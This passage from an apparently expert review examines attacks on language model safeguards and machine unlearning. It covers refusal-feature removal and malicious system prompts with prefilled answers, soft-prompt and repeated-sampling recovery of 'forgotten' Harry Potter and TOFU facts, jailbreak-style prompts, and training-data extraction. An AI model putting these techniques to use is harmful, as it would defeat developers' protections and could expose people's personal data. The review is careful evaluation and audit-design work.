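Even so, defending only against fine-tuning leaves a model open to attacks that take fewer resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, reports tests of three small open-weight models, including one with a safeguard that makes the model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. Without changing any weights, the attackers either combined a malicious system prompt with a prewritten beginning of the answer or removed the internal feature associated with refusal. Both approaches substantially increased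 harmful responses. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal vectors and weights before they release a model.

Tampering tests can also help predict how well untried attacks will work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* compared six tampering attacks with five input attacks. The success of the tampering attacks gave conservative estimates of how well input attacks left out of the analysis would do, tending to overstate the risk.

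Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues took the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a foundation model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model as of October that year. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate paper on fine-tuning its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes. None of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering, although six mentioned selecting training data for safety. The survey also covered six image and video generators, whose developers reported no tampering tests. Casper and colleagues point out that some developers may have run tests without publishing them. The survey does not cover models released since.

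They call for tests that go well beyond fine-tuning, including attacks on internal vectors, merging a model with others, and compressing it by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. They also want developers to report their methods and results openly, and researchers to work out which attack settings are worth testing, since testing them all is impractical. Independent tests are particularly important because papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside teams have found that the best defences last only several hundred.

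Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether needing harmful training data would hold attackers back much more. A soft prompt attack needs no harmful answers to train on, so a shortage of such data would not stop it.

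## Llama 2 models made to forget Harry Potter and invented authors

The attacks described so far tried to get answers that models had learned to withhold. An unlearned model should be harder to attack, because its developer has tried to remove the answer itself. In their 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that Microsoft researchers had made forget the Harry Potter books. They also attacked Llama 2 models that they had themselves made forget some of TOFU's invented authors. The attack recovered information from the Harry Potter model, but neither experiment included the comparisons needed to show how much the models had kept.

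### Replacing the books with generic text

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, rejected gradient ascent on the books' text because most of the words in a novel have little to do with its plot. Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly damage its ability to predict how people introduce themselves. If training made "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would just switch to "Hermione". They therefore tried to replace each word with the one that a model not trained on the books would have predicted.

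They estimated these replacements in two ways. The first used a "reinforced" copy of Llama 2, which they trained further on the books so that it would bring up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. If $v_{\text{base}}$ and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ are the two models' scores for every possible next token, the generic prediction is the token with the highest score in

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinf}} - v_{\text{base}}\big),$$

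where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and $\alpha$ was 5. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies" the original model gives "magic" a score of 4 and "art" a score of 3, and the reinforced copy gives them 5 and 2. The generic score for "magic" is $4 - 5 \times 1 = -1$, while "art" stays at 3 and becomes the new prediction.

This often failed when a passage named a main character, because both models already assigned high probability to the words that came next. For the second method, GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. The original model processed the text with the substitutes in place, and its predictions, adjusted with the formula above, became the training targets for the unaltered text. This trained the model to continue a passage about Harry as if it were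 about someone called Jon.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama 2's pretraining. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that it would "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". On 300 test prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on seven general tests dropped by less than three percentage points. The fine-tuned model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director when asked who he was.

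They also found a few leaks. The model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and could still give the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They thought such leaks revealed only what Wikipedia would, and suggested that the leaks came from material outside the text used for unlearning. They warned that their prompts might miss what a determined attacker could extract, and released the model so that others could try.

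*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing Harry Potter from the model was harder than reported. According to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), the model still gave facts about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian. The unlearning had changed how the model continued English text about the books, and switching languages bypassed that change without any optimisation.

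### The attack on 55 questions

Schwinn and colleagues tested the model with 55 short-answer questions, such as the name of Harry's godfather. The ordinary Llama 2 chat model answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%). They then optimised soft prompts to make the model begin its answer with words that did not give the answer away, such as "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are". With the best universal soft prompt, the unlearned model answered 17 questions correctly (30.9%).

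Some of the recovered answers would have been very hard to guess. Without the attack, the model gave Sarah and Tom as Harry's best friends and placed the village near Hogwarts in a made-up series about Harry Snow. With the attack, it produced the names of Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, the village of Hogsmeade, and Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog. The targets contained none of these names, so the names almost certainly came from the model.

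The keyword scoring was lenient, however. When asked about the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model gave an emoji as the dog's name, then two more emojis for the later books, and finally "Fluffy". The questions also cover facts that any plot summary would include, so correct answers don't show that the model could still recite the novels, which would matter more in a copyright dispute.

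Shorter soft prompts worked better, and so did sharing one soft prompt among all the questions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at least once.

| Soft prompt | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each question | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| Shared by all questions | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Each of Llama 2's vectors has 4,096 numbers, so with 20 vectors the optimiser can adjust 81,920 numbers to produce one short opening. It can make that opening nearly certain in ways that disrupt the text after it. A single shared vector has to make 55 different openings more likely, which probably favours a change that helps with all of them, such as making the model more likely to answer as if it knew the books. Soft prompts with the largest changes also gave poorer results, which fits this explanation.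 The gaps in the table are small, though, and in each row the results for one vector and 20 vectors differ by only three questions.

They also optimised a universal soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest. With this prompt, the model answered 12 of the 42 unseen questions correctly (28.6%). This is the strongest evidence in the experiment because the test questions were held out. The count includes answers decoded from any of the model's 32 layers, and the rate for the normal output alone was 23.8%. The 28.6% is also the best result from three soft prompt lengths. With five vectors, the rate was 16.7%.

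Optimising on half of the questions gave a lower rate on the other half, 17.9% (five of 28). Schwinn and colleagues conclude that using fewer training questions helps the attack generalise. This may be true, but with so few questions, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

Two earlier attacks did much worse, recovering 7.2% and 9.0% of the answers. They search for the answer among the tokens that the model's middle layers rank highly, without optimising the input.

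### Repeated sampling as an attack

Unlearned models can also leak without any soft prompt, if somebody asks the same question many times and lets the model answer at random. A setting called the temperature controls the randomness. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the software picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

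In top-$k$ sampling, the sum covers only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Suppose that after unlearning, "Sarah" has a score of 6 and "Ron" has a score of 2, and that these are the only candidates. A model that always outputs the top token will never output "Ron". Sampling produces "Ron" 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at a temperature of 2. Training that only pushes the right answer below a few wrong ones therefore gives little protection against sampling.

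Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each Harry Potter question, choosing each token from the ten most likely at a temperature of 2. At least one answer was right for 27.8% of the questions. That matches 15 out of 54, so they may have left one question out. An early draft of their paper calls this a surprisingly strong attack. The best soft prompt succeeded on only about two more questions. They chose the temperature by trying a range of values, apparently on the same questions, so 27.8% may slightly overstate how well sampling works.

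Combining sampling with the soft prompt raised the rate to 38.2%, above the original model's 34.5%. Unlearning can't have taught the model new facts about Harry Potter, so the two figures must measure different things. The original model had one try at each question, while the attacked model had at least 20, and the reported score probably counts the output of all 32 layers on each try. Schwinn and colleagues describe the attacked model's 30.9% as close to the original's accuracy, but the original would surely have scored higher with as many tries.

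The result is also uncertain because the test had only 55 questions. With 17 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 44%, which includes the rates for both the original model and plain sampling. Chance can't explain the rise from 3.6%, but the experiment is too small to rank the attacks.

The most useful control would be to run the same attack on the original model, with the same number of tries and the same layers. If the original reached 70%, the unlearned model's 30.9% would mean that unlearning had blocked the attack from recovering more than half of the knowledge it could otherwise reach. If the original reached only 35%, unlearning would have given almost no protection against this attack. A second control, a model trained without any text about Harry Potter, would show how many right answers the procedure produces by itself. That model would be very expensive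 to make, because it would have to be pretrained without material about the books, which is all over the web.

Sampling also reveals leaks on TOFU. In one set of results, *Leak@k* divides the 400 questions about forgotten authors into the 81% that looked safe when the model always picked the most likely token and the 19% that leaked. With random sampling, the average leakage score of the questions that had looked safe rose from 0 to 0.107. The average over all questions hardly changed, which suggests that the other 19% leaked less often than before. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would miss the new leaks.

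### Invented authors in place of private people

Harry Potter is a poor stand-in for a person who wants their data deleted. Maini and colleagues point out that information about famous people and characters is widespread, and that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean. They expect deletion requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents, and TOFU's invented authors represent such people.

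GPT-4 wrote the biographies from preset details, including birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations. In a trial version without these details, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. A model could have guessed many of these facts without seeing the biographies. The final set is more varied, but a model can still guess some answers from an author's name.

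Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on all 200 invented authors, used gradient ascent or gradient difference to make it forget two of them, and then tested it on the 40 questions about those two. The ROUGE-1 score was 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. Soft prompt attacks with the affirmative target raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54, whatever the length of the prompt. A universal soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the questions raised the score to as much as 0.52 on the rest.

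These scores are much harder to interpret than the Harry Potter answers, because there is no result for a model that never learned about the two authors. Maini and colleagues report that Llama 2 had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.364 before any training on TOFU and 0.985 after training on all the invented authors. ROUGE-L counts only shared words that appear in the same order. ROUGE-1 recall can't be lower for the same answers, so a model with no knowledge of the authors would have scored at least 0.364 on that measure.

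The unlearned models therefore seem to have started with lower scores than a model that knew none of the facts, probably because unlearning had damaged their ability to write. Maini and colleagues show one Llama 2 model, unlearned with a related method, that begins a sentence about an author and then repeats the word "running". *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) finds that models unlearned with standard methods score well below a retrained model on larger TOFU forget sets, because most of their output is nonsense. An attack that only got such a model to write normal sentences again would raise its ROUGE score without recovering any facts.

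Repeated tries and familiar phrasing could raise it further. A model fine-tuned on the other 198 authors has learned how TOFU answers are usually worded, so it would probably score above 0.364 even without an attack. The right control is to run the same soft prompt attack on that model. If it also reached about 0.5, the attack's results on the unlearned models would not be evidence of what they remembered. This control takes little extra work, since TOFU's evaluation already requires such a model. It matters even more when the optimisation target contains the answer, as in the experiments in the next section.

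Gradient ascent and gradient difference were also weak methods to begin with. TOFU's main test of forgetting starts from the truth ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased right answer}},$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A statistical test then compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. The result, called forget quality, is a p-value. A value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the two models apart. When Maini and colleagues made Llama 2 forget two authors, no method they tried scored above 0.01. The benchmark had therefore already exposed these models as unsuccessful before Schwinn and colleagues attacked them.

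### Newer unlearning methods against prompts in words

Later methods do much better on forget quality. Two 2026 studies tested whether they also withstand attacks, using prompts made of ordinary text.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write prompts for each question and another to judge how much of the hidden answer each reply revealed. The prompts that revealed the most became the starting point for the next round, with up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. The attack was tested on versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each made to forget 20 authors. The table gives the percentage of the 400 questions whose answers leaked.

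| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 random answers | Refined prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original, and AltPO rewards a plausible false answer while penalising the true one. The SimNPO model looked nearly safe when asked once, but sampling alone exposed almost half of the answers. Rybak and colleagues note that standard forgetting scores didn't reveal this, since they were broadly similar for SimNPO and NPO. The gradient difference model leaked least, but a model that can no longer write properly would also leak little.

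The figures in the last column need some caution because the model writing the prompts had access to the hidden answer. If the answer is that an author writes Star Wars novels, a prompt that mentions a galaxy far away already supplies most of it. An answer target has the same problem, except that here the hint is in words. An expert who checked a sample of the judge's decisions found no false positives among the highest scores, but a reply that repeats a hint would also count as a correct match. Sending the same prompts to a model trained only on the other 180 authors would show how many of the successes came from hints, but the main results don't include such a model. The sampling column is better evidence because nobody refined its prompts in response to the model's replies.

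Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, report much higher rates. They tried eight styles of prompt, such as an appeal to academic research or a false notice that content filters were off, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model made to forget two authors. The prompts succeeded 72.8% of the time after NPO, 74.7% after SimNPO, 75.3% after AltPO and 84.3% after RMU, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning. Yet the SimNPO model had a forget quality of 0.999, meaning the standard test could not distinguish it from a model that had not been trained on data about the two authors.

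The scoring explains at least some of the difference between the two studies' results. Rybak and colleagues counted a leak only when the reply came very close to the full answer, whereas Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues counted any reply that their judge model scored above 0.2 out of 1. One question asked about the occupations of an author's parents, who were a florist and a game developer. The unlearned model wrongly answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge had counted two false answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

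The judge's scores also correlated closely (0.92) with the number of words each reply shared with the reference answer, which the paper treats as support for the judge. But a false answer in the right sentence pattern also shares many words with the reference, so a model that had never been trained on the invented authors might have a high success rate too. The attack results don't include such a model.

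Individual replies are more convincing evidence of surviving information than the averages. The paper's main example is an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The SimNPO model gave his birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. But the AltPO model correctly said that he had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his work. It is hard to see how a model without the training data could have done that. Some of the information had plainly survived, but the published rates don't show how much.

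Translation worked far less well for the invented authors than it had for Harry Potter. Asking the same questions in seven other languages produced a leak in only 2.95% of cases. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. The training data contained the authors' details only in English, which may explain the low rates. The scoring may also have hidden some leaks, because it counted words shared with the reference answer. Even a correct reply in Hindi would have scored close to zero against a reference answer in English.

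### Extracting training text from intact models

Soft prompts can also draw memorised text from models that have not undergone unlearning. In a small test on Llama 3 8B, Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal soft prompt on 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book, to make the model more likely to produce the second sentence when given the first. On 100 other pairs, the prompt raised the ROUGE-1 score of the model's continuations from 0.11 to 0.22.

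They conclude that the attack can extract training data, but a score of 0.22 is weak evidence for that. The soft prompt was optimised on hundreds of real sentences from the book, so it could have picked up their typical length, tone and character names. Any of these would raise the overlap with unseen sentences, even if the model had memorised none of them. A useful control would be to optimise a soft prompt on some pages of a novel published after the model's training and test it on other pages. Counting exact matches is another way to rule out imitation of style.

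*CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2026) counted exact matches, using GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older model whose training data is public, and 15,000 passages from that data. The model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50 exactly. It succeeded on 45.0% of passages without a soft prompt and 65.2% with a 100-vector soft prompt optimised on separate passages. A soft prompt of that size can't contain thousands of unseen passages, so the text must have come from the model.

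The high rate without a soft prompt suggests that the model had memorised these passages unusually well, so the figures don't apply to training data in general. Giving the model more of the real passage helped more than lengthening the soft prompt. In a second dataset, lengthening the soft prompt from 20 vectors to 100 raised the success rate from 55.7% to 64.5%, while lengthening the real text from 50 tokens to 100 raised it from 55.7% to 79.5%. Someone who already has part of a document can therefore extract the rest much more easily.

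Yang and colleagues then edited the model's weights to make the first token of each memorised continuation less likely. They chose the first token because an early mistake disrupts everything after it. Exact 50-token matches fell from 63.9% to zero, with only a small loss on a test of language ability. But the edit does not target the rest of the passage, so it seems to suppress the text rather than remove it, and an attacker who guessed the first word or two might still extract the rest.

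### The European standard for personal data

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case data protection law no longer applies to the model itself. There must be an insignificant likelihood of both extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

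The opinion sets no numerical threshold and leaves authorities to judge each case. Relevant factors include the cost and time needed for extraction, the available technology, and whether the model is public or for internal use. Under the opinion, developers should also document how well the model resists known attacks, such as those that make it repeat its training data.

This standard is hard for an open-weight model to meet, because anyone can download the model and ask it the same question a hundred times. An authority could easily regard such repeated sampling as a reasonably likely means. A soft prompt attack takes more skill, but it runs on ordinary research hardware and doesn't require knowing the answer. Asking each question once, as many unlearning evaluations do, would not be enough to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant.

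The standard concerns data about people whose information was in the training set, so a correct guess alone does not show that a model has kept someone's data. To interpret a score like the 0.5 on TOFU, an authority would also need the result of the same attack on a model trained without the person's records. This comparison would be less necessary if the model reproduced a long, unusual sentence about the person word for word.

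## Random strings and models without the knowledge: when the soft prompt supplies the answer

The TOFU experiments in the previous section lacked a comparison with a model that had never learned about the invented authors. Chen and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, optimising soft prompts to produce the complete answer. The prompts elicited the answers about as easily from models that had never seen those answers as from models trained on them.

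### Counting soft tokens

Chen and colleagues tested an audit that compares how many soft tokens are needed to make a model produce the whole answer before and after unlearning. They appended the soft tokens to the question and optimised them for up to 3,000 steps. If that failed, they doubled the number of tokens, to a maximum of 16. They ran every question five times.

They applied this to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models. One copy of each had no training on TOFU, another learned all 200 invented authors, and seven more learned all 200 and then unlearned 20 of them by different methods. The only component of these methods not covered in earlier sections is KL, which penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed.

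| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: "I don't know" training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned: gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned: KL | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned: NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned: NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| Unlearned: NPO with KL | 3.23 | 3.24 |

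With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against the audit. Llama 2 has no knowledge of the authors before training on TOFU and recites the answers almost word for word afterwards, yet the count barely changes, and in Llama 3 it changes in the wrong direction. A model that can already recite the answers should hardly need a soft prompt. The count therefore seems to depend mostly on how hard the optimisation is, and very little on the knowledge in the model.

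Chen and colleagues compared every pair of models with a t-test and found no significant difference, but this doesn't prove that there is none. The smallest p-value, 0.509, came from comparing Llama 2 before unlearning with Llama 2 after "I don't know" training, which averaged 2.95 and 3.40 soft tokens. With the published standard deviations (3.35 and 3.20), that gap gives this p-value if each model has about 47 observations, although the forget set has 400 questions. With one observation per question, the p-value would be about 0.05. A test with 47 observations per model would usually miss a real difference of one soft token. The count is also coarse, because doubling skips most numbers up to 16, and the number of optimisation steps might reveal differences that the count misses. Even so, the count doesn't separate models with the knowledge from models without it by the wide margin an auditor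 needs.

They also tried to tell the models apart by the soft tokens themselves. A classifier learned to separate single soft tokens made for the untrained model from those made for the trained one, but it didn't generalise to the unlearned models.

For Microsoft's Harry Potter model, the number of soft tokens needed to produce an answer depended most on the text around the question. It averaged 4.6 with the plain question, 6.5 with two line breaks added and 4.1 in the chat format. Llama 3, which had not unlearned the books, needed 5.6. In the chat format, the unlearned model also revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when Chen and colleagues rephrased the questions by hand. The rephrased questions are better evidence than any of the soft prompts that the model still knew the books, because nobody had optimised them towards the answers.

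### Random strings

Some TOFU answers are guessable, so the untrained models might have guessed them. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues replaced the answers with strings of random characters, drawn from the 94 visible ones on a standard keyboard. They gave the model only a soft prompt, which they optimised to make the model produce the string. A single soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. The optimisation succeeded on all five strings tested at each length, although some runs needed up to ten restarts from different random points.

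Information theory shows where such a string must come from. Choosing one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a random character takes $\log_2 94 \approx 6.55$ bits and 150 of them take

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits.}$$

The model's weights are the same for every string, so the soft prompt alone determines which of the $94^{150}$ possible strings comes out. The model acts as a decoder that turns the soft prompt into text.

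One vector has ample room for this. In these models it consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each, it holds 65,536 bits. The string takes up 1.5% of that. A fact requires far less. For example, picking one birthplace from a list of a hundred cities takes 6.6 bits.

In this experiment, a soft prompt of ten vectors produced less than three times as many characters as one vector did, a surprisingly small increase. Chen and colleagues stopped at ten because they lacked computing power, and they don't claim to have found a limit.

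### How much one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the limit. They were interested in compressing text, but their method amounts to an attack with an answer target, using a single trainable vector and the whole text as the target. If $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $b$ the bits per entry and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the vector can't determine more than

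$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this comes to about 3,860. In practice, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of a book, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For random words, where the model's knowledge of English is of little use, the figure was 792.

The number of tokens a vector can store depends on how predictable the text is, but the number of bits hardly does. To measure the vector's own contribution, Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the model's uncertainty about the text (its cross-entropy in bits) with the vector from its uncertainty without it. In Llama 3.1, one vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty for old books, 4,800 for fan fiction published after the model's training and 4,500 for random words. The model had probably seen the books in training, but this gave it no real advantage. Each model perfectly reproduced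 any text whose total uncertainty was below that model's limit.

This explains why the audit couldn't tell the TOFU models apart. Suppose a soft prompt must supply 20 bits to get an answer from a model that has learned it and 160 bits from one that hasn't. Both amounts are far below 4,900 bits, so one vector is enough in either case. To detect the difference, an auditor would need a prompt that could hold 20 bits but not 160.

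Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one vector held 512 tokens and sixteen held 7,168. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors would be enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens. Older models had much less capacity. One vector held only 160 tokens in Pythia 1.4B, so the risk that a soft prompt supplies the answer depends partly on the model.

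Reproducing a text doesn't require knowledge of its content. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up that adds one token at a time until reconstruction fails, suggests that the vector may work by brittle steering, for instance by capturing the model's attention, without giving the model information it can use flexibly. If a soft prompt produces the claim that an author was born in Kuwait City, auditors could test for this steering by leaving the prompt in place and asking which country the author comes from. A model that has only been steered into a fixed sentence may well answer incorrectly.

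The check isn't conclusive, because trained vectors can sometimes teach usable facts. *Novel-WD* (2024) tested whether a frozen 7-billion-parameter model could learn new facts from a trained prefix. The model answered considerably better with 20 vectors than with 1, but no better with 100 than with 20. The paper suggests that prefixes may have limited capacity for facts. This limit is far below the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues found for verbatim text, which makes sense if teaching a fact is harder than making the model output a given sentence.

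### Prompting a model that has learned nothing

The theoretical results are more extreme. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that trainable vectors placed before the input can make a single attention head, a basic part of a language model, approximate any continuous function. This proof and similar ones rely on weights chosen to make this possible, so they don't show that it happens in a trained model.

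Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, get rid of this assumption by using random weights. Their network has a single attention layer and no training whatever, and they calculate a soft prompt that makes it approximate a chosen function $f$. The prompted network imitates a classical statistical method, which stores examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of the function and answers a new query $x$ with a weighted average,

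$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big),$$

where $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With $h = 1$ and the two examples $f(1) = 10$ and $f(3) = 20$, the answer at $x = 1.5$ is 12.7, because the first example is closer. Each vector of the soft prompt stands for one stored example, and more vectors give a better approximation. The network contributes only the averaging, so everything that it appears to know about $f$ is in the prompt. This is a very small network working on numbers, though, and a language model with dozens of trained layers may use a soft prompt quite differently.

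Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind illustrated the same point with learned soft prompts. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, they found that soft prompts could turn even untrained networks into good predictors of flips of a biased coin. Prompts of real tokens were much less effective at the same length. But no prompt could make a network trained on coins of every possible bias predict optimally for a mixture of two particular coins. Most methods of changing the network's weights don't have this limitation.

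Another limit applies to any transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A short universal soft prompt therefore can't store the answers to an unlimited list of questions. The limit offers little protection for lists as short as those in most unlearning tests. If each of the 55 Harry Potter answers took 20 bits, together they would take 1,100 bits, less than a quarter of what one vector held in Llama 3.1.

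### Text prompts can carry information too

A typed prompt holds much less than a soft prompt, but Feng and colleagues argue that it may hold enough to spoil an audit. They examined an attack that places 100 optimised tokens before the questions in a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. With a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, these tokens can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits.}$$

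The attack had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a test of just under 1,300 questions. Each question has four options, so naming the right one takes 2 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the recovered answers needed

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits.}$$

The two figures are close enough that the prefix could have contained the answers.

It would need much less room than this. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right with no information, and the theoretical minimum for reaching 55% accuracy is about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total. The prefix could hold almost four times that amount.

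However, the bit count establishes only that the prefix has room for the answers. The attack optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, which can hardly have revealed the answers to more than a thousand others. By contrast, a soft prompt optimised towards the answer itself has both room for that answer and a source to get it from.

Feng and colleagues therefore tested whether a prefix could carry information into a model. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the biology test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on this model using seven of the questions. They put the prefix before every question and gave the test to the original Llama, which had not been trained on it. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or roughly 180 more correct answers. They conclude that optimising a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set.

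The result shows that an optimised prefix can raise the score of a model that has unlearned nothing, so a rise of this size in an unlearned model isn't proof that unlearning failed. It is less certain whether the prefix carried facts about biology. The original model already scored above chance, and the prefix may have helped it use what it knew or handle the multiple-choice format, which has a large effect on these scores. A good control would be to overfit the first model to shuffled, mostly wrong answers and repeat the procedure. If the resulting prefix raised accuracy just as much, the extra 14 points would not depend on the correct answers.

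Fine-tuning can leak information in a similar way. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. The model became significantly better at questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess.

From this they derive a principle of minimal information injection, under which an evaluation should put as little new information as possible into the model under test. They want evaluators to publish an "injection budget", the number of bits an attack is allowed to carry. They admit that counting bits is a rough method, because nobody can yet measure how efficiently a model uses them.

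They also recommend the adversarial compression ratio as a strict test. This is the length of a passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If a 10-token prompt elicits a 60-token passage, the ratio is 6, and the prompt was probably too short to spell out the passage. A high ratio after unlearning is strong evidence that the text is still in the model, but a low ratio is inconclusive. The ratio makes sense only for real tokens, because a soft token would count as one token of prompt even if it held 1,568 tokens of text.

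### Does the criticism reach affirmative targets?

Chen and colleagues did not test affirmative targets, which Schwinn and colleagues used in their attacks on unlearned models. The random strings show that a soft prompt can supply whatever it was optimised to produce, but with an affirmative target the optimiser is not given an answer such as "Hogsmeade" and so cannot write it into the vectors. Answer targets worked on every question and every model, given enough steps, whereas affirmative targets recovered fewer than a third of the Harry Potter answers. Because affirmative targets often fail, a success can give an auditor some evidence that the model retains the answer.

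The title of Chen and colleagues' paper is therefore broader than their evidence. In the preprint, they call soft token attacks "an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning". In the abstract of the version published in November 2025, they say that the attacks can be inadequate, limit the finding to "a strong auditor setting" and conclude that auditors must use the attacks carefully. This describes the experimental results more fairly.

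Information about the answers can still enter an affirmative-target attack through the scoring. An evaluator who picks the one right response out of 100 can supply up to 6.6 bits. With 20 attempts and 32 layers read at each attempt, there are 640 candidates, and picking one can supply up to 9.3 bits. That would often be enough for a birth year or an occupation, but not for the title of an invented author's obscure novel. Choosing the best soft prompt length or sampling temperature after looking at the results adds a little more information.

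Guessing is a separate problem that remains whichever target is chosen. The patterns that helped Phi-1.5 could also help a universal soft prompt optimised on part of the same question set.

The line between the two kinds of target isn't sharp either. Chen and colleagues think an attacker who knows part of a text could probably use that part as the target and let the model complete the rest. They see this as a danger when someone has a rough idea of what a developer removed. An auditor has to discount whatever the target gave away, so if the target includes the first half of a sentence, only the second half can count as evidence.

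### What a sound audit needs

An auditor should keep the answer out of the target, test on questions not used in the optimisation, and fix the number of attempts in advance. Most importantly, the auditor should also attack the two controls described in the previous section, the original model and a model that never had the knowledge. If the original scores 80%, the unlearned model 50% and the model without the knowledge 45%, only 5 of the unlearned model's 50 percentage points suggest leftover knowledge, and unlearning has removed 30 of the 35 points that the attack could detect. If the model without the knowledge scores only 10%, the same 50% is a serious failure of unlearning.

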